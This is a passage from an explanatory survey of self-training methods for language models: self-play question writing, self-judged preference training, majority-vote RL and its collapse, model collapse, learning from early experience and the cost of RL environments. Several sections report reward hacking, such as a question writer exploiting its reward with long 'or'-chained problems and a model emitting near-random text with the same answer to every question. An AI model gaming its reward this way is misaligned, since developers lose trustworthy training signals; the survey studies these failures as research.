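After a fourth round, the score dropped to 46.5%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Larger models peaked later, but all the sizes that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse.

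Wrong answers may contribute to the decline, but they don't seem to fully explain it. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that agreed with GPT-4o fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. But the smallest model began to decline when Gemini judged about 71% of its majority answers correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also narrows what it produces and strengthens its biases.

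Using one model for both roles worked less well than using separate models. Its score peaked after the first round, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start, at 63% compared with 71%. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence cannot make them wrong.

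R-Zero still relied on human ideas of what makes a good question. Its prompt instructed the Challenger to act as an expert who writes competition problems and to aim for a question that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The model could follow these instructions only because it had learned what such competitions are like during pretraining.

### How self-set questions drift

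A model can also earn the reward without producing a better set of questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured how varied R-Zero's questions were by counting different pairs of neighbouring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, mostly because the questions had become far longer and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder, which the researchers again attribute mainly to length.

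*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found two ways in which questions can look more varied than they are. R-Zero penalised similar questions only within a batch, so the Challenger could return to old ones in later rounds. The penalty also compared wording, so it could miss questions that are worded differently but solved the same way. For example, one puzzle might ask how many chickens and rabbits there are, given the number of heads and legs, and another might ask about cars and other vehicles with a given number of wheels.

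Their remedy was to keep a memory of past questions and compare the methods needed to solve them. A coding model turned each question into a short program, replacing details such as chickens or cars with neutral names, and a second network measured how similar the programs were. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6% in mathematics, compared with R-Zero's 49.1%. The model still trained on solutions chosen by majority vote, so the greater variety of questions delayed the plateau but did not make the solutions more reliable.

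### Adding documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds outside information in the form of 20,000 documents, mostly about mathematics and general reasoning topics. One model both writes and answers the questions. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a document and writes a question with an answer taken from that passage. As the Reasoner, it answers without seeing the passage. This gives the Challenger an advantage it lacks when both roles have the same information.

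In one example, the passage gave the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the model generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later it generated a problem about an alien planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km.

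Training raised Qwen3-4B's average score across 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%, and three other base models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, the model reached 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. Training the Challenger also helped, since Qwen3-4B reached only 43.0% when a much larger model wrote the questions but did not learn from the results.

Liu and colleagues also tried different rewards for the Challenger. The Absolute Zero formula produced the lowest score of the four they tested, 40.7%, while their own, which peaks when half the attempts succeed, gave 44.9%. They argue that the Absolute Zero formula confuses difficulty with learning value. (The overall averages in this comparison do not all match the separate mathematics and general scores, by about a point, but the order stays the same after correction.)

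Chae and colleagues got the opposite result with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, where a reward that peaks at 50% success lowered accuracy by 2%. The difference may come from how reliable the answers are, though neither group tested this. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts is probably just hard if Python computed the answer, but if a model extracted the answer from a document, the answer may be wrong. A reward that favours such questions would then favour errors.

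### Adding a few human examples

In December 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed a compromise called R-Few. It keeps R-Zero's two models but gives them a small random sample of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The Challenger gets zero to five of these examples before writing each question. The Solver trains on both human and model-written questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for it, with extra weight on the human ones.

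The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that other researchers trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | Human material used after pretraining | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
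| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | About 2,300 examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | About 11,600 examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the human examples than with all of them, but the smaller model did clearly better with the full set. "Minimal" supervision is also relative, since 11,600 examples is more than all of GSM8K. The saving comes from taking examples from an existing collection instead of paying people to write them.

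A small set of human examples seemed to keep the questions from drifting during self-play. The questions stayed stable in length and variety while becoming more difficult. The examples also influenced what the model learned. When the researchers drew them from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and examples from mathematics brought the broadest improvement.

### Longer runs in 2026

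Two projects in 2026 extended self-play to longer training runs, but not to larger models. Li and colleagues ran their five rounds with models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner is still the largest self-play model among these systems, so the 2026 projects do not show whether its gains would keep growing with model size.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test, reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean and counted how many it eventually proved. For each unsolved problem, a copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for practice. Another copy, the Guide, scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity. The reward for the copy that wrote the problems was the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward much like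 Absolute Zero's.

After 6.3 million attempts, the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had used about 1,900 attempts per target problem, counting its practice. Ordinary RL on the same problems is a better comparison, and fitted curves suggested that self-play would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary RL.

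The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what had sustained the improvement:

- Without either the target problems or the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary RL. The question writer produced plenty of difficult problems, but practising on them did not help with the targets. This version was the closest to Absolute Zero.
- With target problems but no Guide, the question writer learned to exploit its reward. Over 80% of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length.
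- When the question writer did not learn, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and ran short of useful practice. AlphaProof's extra training on single hard problems had also used a fixed question writer.

The target problems mattered more than the Guide. The projected final success rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points.

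Both additions brought back human input. Most of the target problems came from a public collection of mathematics questions, which a program had translated into Lean. To write the Guide's instructions, Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems the model produced, and told the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns for itself which practice is useful.

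## Self-training without an outside check: the Knights and Knaves experiment

Python checked the Absolute Zero Reasoner's answers to puzzles. R-Zero instead checked answers against the model's own most common answer, and its scores eventually fell. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model loses without an outside check. They gave it questions without answers, had it judge its own solutions, and compared the result with training on the correct answers. The model usually improved, but less than with correct answers.

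### A puzzle with two people

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". There are four possibilities:

| Ana | Ben | Ana's statement | Ben's statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False, but a knight can't lie | True | No |
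| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False, but a knight can't lie | No |
| Knave | Knave | True, but a knave must lie | False | No |

So Ana is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities, so a puzzle with eight people has 256. A program generates the puzzles along with their solutions, so the researchers could withhold the answers from the model and still measure its accuracy exactly. In most experiments, they trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

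### How the model labels its own solutions

The same model served as generator and verifier. It wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, then judged each solution 16 times under a different prompt. Individual judgements were unreliable, so the researchers set a threshold, usually 60%. At 60%, a solution counted as good if the verifier judged it correct at least 10 times, and as bad if the verifier judged it correct 6 times or fewer. The researchers discarded the rest.

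A good and a bad solution to the same puzzle formed a preference pair, like those that human labellers produce for RLHF. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log R_{\text{good}}-\log R_{\text{bad}})\big)\big]$$

Here R_good is the good solution's current probability divided by its probability before training, and R_bad is the same ratio for the bad solution. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β is a setting. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the good solution and halved that of the bad one, the difference between the logarithms is log 2 − log ½ = 1.39, and the loss is 0.22, down from 0.69 at the start. If the verifier labelled the pair the wrong way round, the same training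 makes the wrong solution more likely.

Qi and colleagues also tried three more elaborate versions. In one, the verifier wrote feedback and the generator revised its solution, and each pair consisted of a rejected attempt and the accepted revision that followed it. In another, they repeated the whole process with the improved model. In the last, they trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

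### Self-generated labels against correct answers

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, started at 31.0%. For the comparison, the researchers replaced the verifier's judgements with a check against the true solution.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Own judgements | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round with revision | 42.2% | Not reported |
| Three rounds, 2–3 people | 44.1% | Not reported |
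| One round, 2–5 people mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Two stages, 2–3 people then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The paper's introduction compares all the self-trained results with 53.3%, a figure that took two stages of training to reach, so the simpler methods look worse than they were. With the same number of stages, training on the model's own judgements produced about three-fifths of the gain from training on correct answers, both in one round (9.7 points out of 15.6) and in two stages (13.8 out of 22.3).

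Correct answers mattered most on the harder puzzles. When the model used its own judgements in the easy stage and correct answers in the harder one, it also reached 53.3%. With the order reversed, it reached 48.0% at best. If this holds more generally, developers with a limited budget for human answers could spend it on the hardest problems.

Self-training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Over three rounds, the accuracy of a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues did not report the 32-attempt result for training with correct answers, so this experiment can't show whether correct answers would have widened the range of puzzles the model could solve.

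### A model has to be good enough to judge itself

| Model | Start | Own judgements, best threshold | With revision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model barely improved at one of the four thresholds and got worse at the other three. Someone without the answers would not have known which threshold to choose. The largest model came within a point of the result with correct answers, although the run with correct answers was a single round without revision. Factors other than size also mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own judgements but reached 30.6% with correct answers.

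To see why the small model failed, Qi and colleagues tested the verifiers on 100 solutions, half of them correct. The 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 correct solutions and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, an accuracy of 55%. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 72%. The 1B model accepted 16 correct solutions and 15 wrong ones, so its labels contained very little information.

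Revision has a similar requirement. In another sample of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong. For the 1B model, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Smaller gains outside the puzzles

Qi and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 examples built from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions with no easily checked answer. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but it did not improve on GSM8K. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples brought little further improvement and lowered some scores.

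The researchers suspect that the verifier could not tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on open-ended questions. That may be right, but verifier accuracy can't be the only factor. The 4B model gained much less on MATH than on the logic puzzles, even though it judged MATH solutions with 81% to 89% accuracy, depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. It also had less room to improve on MATH, and its training questions there differed from the test questions.

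### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting, which R-Zero used, lets a model label its own work without a verifier prompt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to the test questions themselves, without using their answers. The model answered each question 64 times and received a reward of 1 for each response that matched the most common answer. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH problems, but slightly lowered it on graduate-level science questions. The trained model's average accuracy exceeded the original model's accuracy under majority voting, because the votes became more accurate as the model improved.

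Some of this gain probably came from finishing answers properly. For a smaller model, accuracy on the easiest MATH problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Some base models improve even with random rewards, so a large gain does not prove that the votes were informative.

Majority voting fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model overlooks the word "two" in Beth's four batches of two dozen cookies. It calculates 48 ÷ 16 = 3 instead of 96 ÷ 16 = 6. In ten attempts, it answers 3 five times, 6 three times and something else twice. The wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward, while the three correct attempts earn nothing. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how the majority answer's share p would grow if training fully optimised each round's reward:

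$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

A smaller β allows the model to move further in each round. If e^(1/β) is 2, an invented value, the odds of the wrong answer double every time:

| Round | Answer 3 (wrong) | Answer 6 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that adding votes makes the result more stable but can't correct a majority that is wrong. If a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three votes and 21% with 15.

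Zuo and colleagues explain why training can still work when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong attempts gave different answers from one another, so they didn't match the majority answer and correctly received no reward. But a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee that training reinforces the right answer. If two of ten attempts at Beth's problem give 3, one gives the correct answer, 6, and the other seven all differ, seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer, 3.

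### From agreement to the same answer every time

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* On two sets of mathematics problems, this method at first matched training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because its attempts all match.

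*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 training steps, correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed in a chemistry question, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics question that it had solved correctly. Both attempts earned full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training stayed stable when they took the labels from the original model and never updated them. It also stayed stable when they used only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how strongly the model's answers agreed. They could also tell when to stop by testing the model on 1% of the problems, about 174, using known answers, which requires little human input but is still an outside check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes newer safeguards,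 including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

He and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. All five helped at first and then failed. Even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 or fewer problems was stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one run, the majority answers to nearly all of the 32 training problems were wrong, yet the model improved on other tests.

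Ding (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. As the number of problems grows, changes to the model that affect only one problem receive a smaller share of the training signal, while changes that affect every problem, such as a general preference for answering 0, receive a signal from all of them. With enough problems, the shared preference can determine the model's answers before it settles on a separate answer to each problem. In Ding's test on a small network, removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

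### Model collapse and the effect of a filter

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a different process, which takes place over several generations of models and involves no reward. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degeneration that occurs when each generation trains on data produced by earlier ones. Rare material disappears first, and later generations produce text with little variety or resemblance to the original data.

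Rare facts can disappear by chance alone. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains it. A new model trained only on those texts can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. Imperfect training adds more errors. In an experiment with a small language model, Shumailov and colleagues found that each generation learned part of the task but made more errors. Keeping a random 10% of the original human text in every generation's training data greatly reduced the damage.

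Filtering changes the outcome because a model often produces good answers that it can't identify. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its 50 best candidates included an accurate answer 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most likely was accurate only 19.2% of the time.

The filter doesn't have to be perfect. For a simple classifier with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training on filtered examples works as long as the generator's error rate stays below

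$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

where φ is the chance that the filter keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Below this limit, correct examples outnumber wrong ones among those that remain. Applying the formula to the verifiers in the Knights and Knaves experiment gives a rough idea of why some of them worked:

| Verifier | Keeps correct | Keeps wrong | Highest tolerable error rate | Model's error rate, 2–3 people |
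|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32% | 30% | 52% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 42% | 55% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B after one round | 62% | 18% | 78% | 29% |

The 1B model made far too many errors for its weak filter, while the 4B model's errors were within its filter's limit. This is only an analogy, since DPO also learns from rejected solutions and the verifier figures come from small samples. But it fits the results and explains how a judge that was right only 55% of the time could still be useful.

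A verifier's errors eventually limit the improvement. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated training on data approved by an outside verifier, either a person or a better model. In its mathematical model, the learner improves at first but ends up matching the verifier, including any mistakes. An outside verifier can therefore add knowledge that the learner lacks, while a learner that verifies its own data can only make better use of the knowledge it already has.

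### Inputs that remained, and conditions the experiment left out

| Human input | Knights and Knaves experiment |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text behind Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5 |
| Tasks | Puzzles from a program that people designed |
| Reasoning traces | None during the experiment |
| Answers or checkers | None for self-training, but instructions on how to judge a solution |
| Preference judgements | None during the experiment |
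| Environments | None |

The models had already gone through instruction tuning, which they needed to act as judges. The researchers also used a stronger model, which could see the correct answers, to compare verifier prompts, so the experiment used some outside information.

Qi and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, environments and help from other models, so their results don't set a limit on self-improvement in general. For every puzzle, a program could have instantly tested each statement against a proposed solution, which would have removed most of the verifier's errors without anyone supplying an answer.

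The researchers didn't train a model larger than 12 billion parameters, but they tested Gemma 3 27B as a judge of the logic puzzles. Its accuracy reached 90% with the best prompt, compared with 60% for the 4B model. Much stronger models might therefore close the gap on puzzles like these.

Whether self-judgement works depends on how hard solutions are to check, as well as on the strength of the model. In a study by He and colleagues, small models judged their own solutions to the number game Countdown, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. The score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from just over 60% to more than 80% without collapsing. Self-judgement is most likely to fail on open-ended questions, where developers most need a substitute for human answers.

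## Agents that learn by acting: early experience and training environments

An agent that browses a website or edits a program gets new information after every action, such as a search result or an error message, whereas a model that judges its own answers can draw only on what it has already learned. At first, developers trained most such agents to copy demonstrations and made little use of this new information. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to train agents on it, and AI companies have begun to spend heavily on environments where agents can practise.

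### Why agents first learned from demonstrations

A demonstration records an expert carrying out a task. Each step pairs a state, meaning what the agent can see, with the expert's next action. For a web agent, the state might be the text and buttons on a page, and the action might be a click. Researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these pairs "imitation learning".

Imitation learning needs no reward, which is useful because many environments don't provide one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that seems to have submitted a web form successfully but never finds out whether it filled in each field correctly. Reinforcement learning is also harder on long tasks, because the step that went wrong is harder to identify, and on most real websites, because they have no standard way to return to the starting point for another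 attempt.

But demonstrations cover few situations. An expert who books a flight enters valid dates, so the demonstration doesn't show the error message that follows an invalid one. If the agent later enters an invalid date, it reaches a page unlike any in its training data and is likely to make another mistake. Lambert described errors compounding in the same way in models that copy a teacher. Extra demonstrations help only gradually, because each one follows a single path through a task.

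### Trying the actions the expert did not take

Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations as starting points for exploration. At each state in a demonstration, the agent also tried several actions that the expert had not chosen, and the researchers recorded what happened. This data, which they call early experience, shows the consequences of actions, as Silver and Sutton wanted, but includes no reward.

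One test was ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. In one task, the agent has to put two books on a bed and has just reached a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. If the agent examines the desk instead, the simulator returns "Nothing happens."

The researchers trained on these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the state that follows an action, such as the reply to examining the desk. It then goes through ordinary imitation learning. In self-reflection, the model sees the expert's action, a few alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone. The two losses are

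$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(c_i^j,a_i\mid s_i)$$

Here s_i is a state from a demonstration, a_i is the expert's action, a_i^j is the agent's j-th alternative action, s_i^j is the state that alternative leads to, and c_i^j is the explanation. Both losses have the same form as the SFT loss, so neither method needs a reward or a separate simulator.

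The ALFWorld demonstrations contained 21,031 steps. The researchers added eight alternatives to the expert's action at each step, which yielded 189,279 examples for prediction. They drew the alternatives at random from the permitted actions, so the agent did not choose what to explore. On several other tests, the model proposed its own alternatives.

### Results of early experience

The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on seven of the eight tests. All three methods used the same number of training steps.

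| Test | Imitation only | With prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
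| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Gains were smaller on the eighth test, which involved answering questions with a search engine. Self-reflection helped most where the agent had to satisfy several constraints, as in planning a trip within a budget. On realistic websites, all the methods still failed more than nine times out of ten.

The explanations helped only when the model had seen the results of the alternatives. When it explained the expert's actions without trying any others, much as STaR used hints, success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations may contain invented facts. They also tried DPO, with the expert's action as the good response and an alternative as the bad one. DPO reached 53.1% on WebShop, but training collapsed within tens of steps.

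Early experience also helped on tasks unlike those in training. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the model's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1% with prediction and to 72.7% with self-reflection. These gains were larger than those on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tool-use problems, where the agent might lack a function or some information, the best success rate was only 8.0%, up from 6.7%.

Early experience beat imitation learning trained on all the demonstrations while using an eighth of them on WebShop and half of them on ALFWorld.

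Where the environment did provide a reward, the researchers continued with GRPO. These are the results for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training before RL | ALFWorld after RL | WebShop after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 0.8% |
| Imitation only | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| With prediction | 97.7% | 91.4% |
| With self-reflection | 98.5% | 89.8% |

As with STaR, RL could do little to improve a model that had no early successes, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 0% on WebShop. Qwen-2.5-7B started at 0.8%, and RL alone raised its score to 64.8%. Demonstrations gave both models enough early successes to learn from.

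Early experience reduces the need for demonstrations but still starts from them. It also assumes the expert was right. But WebShop's 1,571 human demonstrations included some poor choices, and the researchers kept only the shorter successful ones for self-reflection.

Many of the other "experts" were models. For Tau-Bench, another Llama model attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept an attempt that earned full reward. For the search questions, they kept attempts that matched a known answer. The later training used no rewards, but the researchers had already used rewards and answer keys to help select some of its data.

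### The parts of an RL environment

Learning by trial and error on a larger scale requires environments with reliable scoring. The research group Epoch AI published a detailed account of how companies build these environments, in which Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that make them.

An environment determines which actions an agent can take and what effect they have. Each task adds a prompt with the objective and a grader that scores the attempt. One example is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. The objective is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The agent reads a structured version of the page, clicks and types, and the grader checks the listing it chose. In a coding environment, the agent gets a software project with a failing test, and the grader runs the tests after the agent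 edits the code.

A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but coding environments often have only one task each because it is fairly easy to set up a project in a particular state.

A useful task must be difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, developers might replace the task with a harder one. The interviewees considered it most important that the grader resist cheating.

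### What environments cost

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI developers also have their own teams. Copying websites takes a lot of routine programming, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that AI companies outsource much of it because doing it themselves would slow them down. Software companies may also help build environments around their own products.

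| Item | Price reported by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights to an environment multiply its price by four or five. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Leading developers spend much more than that on computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

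Training on a task can cost more in computation than the task costs to buy. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells environments, assumes a price of $15 per million tokens and about 100,000 tokens per attempt, or $1.50 per attempt. RL needs many attempts per task, and Barber and Denain quote a Mechanize estimate of about $2,400 of computation per task. If a $200 task has a faulty grader, most of the money wasted is therefore spent on computation. Mechanize benefits from this argument, but the argument holds whenever computation costs more than the task.

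Investors expect the market for training environments to grow. In July 2026, the same week that Mercor bought Deeptune, the environment builder Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

### Has human work moved from solutions to tasks?

People in the industry describe a shift from writing solutions to writing tasks and graders. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes a "giant transition" around 2024. It says developers used to hire low-skilled crowdworkers to produce examples for models to copy, but now want teams of software engineers, lawyers and doctors to work on evaluations and environments. Mercor sells this work, but older data companies have also moved into environments, which supports its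 account. The economics also favour the shift. If a task costs $1,000 to create and a model attempts it 1,000 times, the human work costs $1 per scored attempt.

People who make tasks often still have to solve them. If a model never succeeds, someone may need to complete the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible. A grader for a spreadsheet task may compare the model's work with a reference solution, which someone has to provide. Developers, especially those with less advanced RL systems, also use environments to collect successful attempts for SFT. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was hard to say how much customers used environments this way.

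Published spending figures don't show how far human work has shifted from writing solutions to writing tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but nobody has published a separate figure for environments. The best-supported conclusion is that task writing has become a major new kind of human work, while solution writing has become less important, though experts are still paid for it.

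The new work is also hard to expand. Interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking what they produced. One worried that contractors would have a language model do the work. These difficulties give developers a strong reason to automate the work themselves.

### Self-play on real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model both create and repair bugs (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*). They criticise self-play that relies only on a Python interpreter, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does, because a person could learn everything about Python that way but not the knowledge that programmers have built into real software. They therefore gave their model existing software projects, each in a container with everything needed to run it.

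Suppose a shop's program adds tax to each order, and a test checks the total. The model, acting as bug injector, removes both the tax calculation and the test, so the remaining tests pass. The same model, acting as solver, then receives the deleted test as a description of what the program should do. It earns +1 if its repair makes all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

Before the solver starts, a program checks the bug. Some tests that passed in the original project must now fail. If the bug involves several files, the program restores each one separately and confirms that at least one failing test then passes, which ensures that every changed file contributes to the bug. The injector's reward depends on these checks and on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

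$$r_{\text{inject}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward for a bug is 0.775 when one in eight repair attempts succeeds, but only 0.1 when half succeed. When a repair fails, the damaged program can become a new problem. These second-order bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else.

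The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through RL. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same containers on human-written problem descriptions and the matching tests. The self-play model scored higher throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which self-play never used.

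Training the model only to create bugs made it worse at solving problems, and training it only to repair bugs from earlier runs produced smaller gains than full self-play, in which it did both. A fixed set of problems does not change as the solver improves, which may also help explain why training on the human problems worked less well.

The instructions for creating bugs mattered more than the difficulty reward. Without guidance, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes. It learned more when the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. Rewarding difficulty brought almost no benefit over rewarding any bug that passed the checks. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy success rate gives the injector too little information about how to improve.

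The method removes human descriptions of problems, but its checker still depends on people. The model had to find out how to run the tests by itself, but every test file had to exist in the original project, so the project's programmers had already specified much of the correct behaviour. The most effective way of creating bugs also used the history of the programmers' changes.

### Environments that models generate

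Developers of large models now generate many of their own environments. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used 85,267 agent tasks. Most involved real tools, such as a search engine or a software project, but 4,417 came from 1,827 environments that an agent had created.

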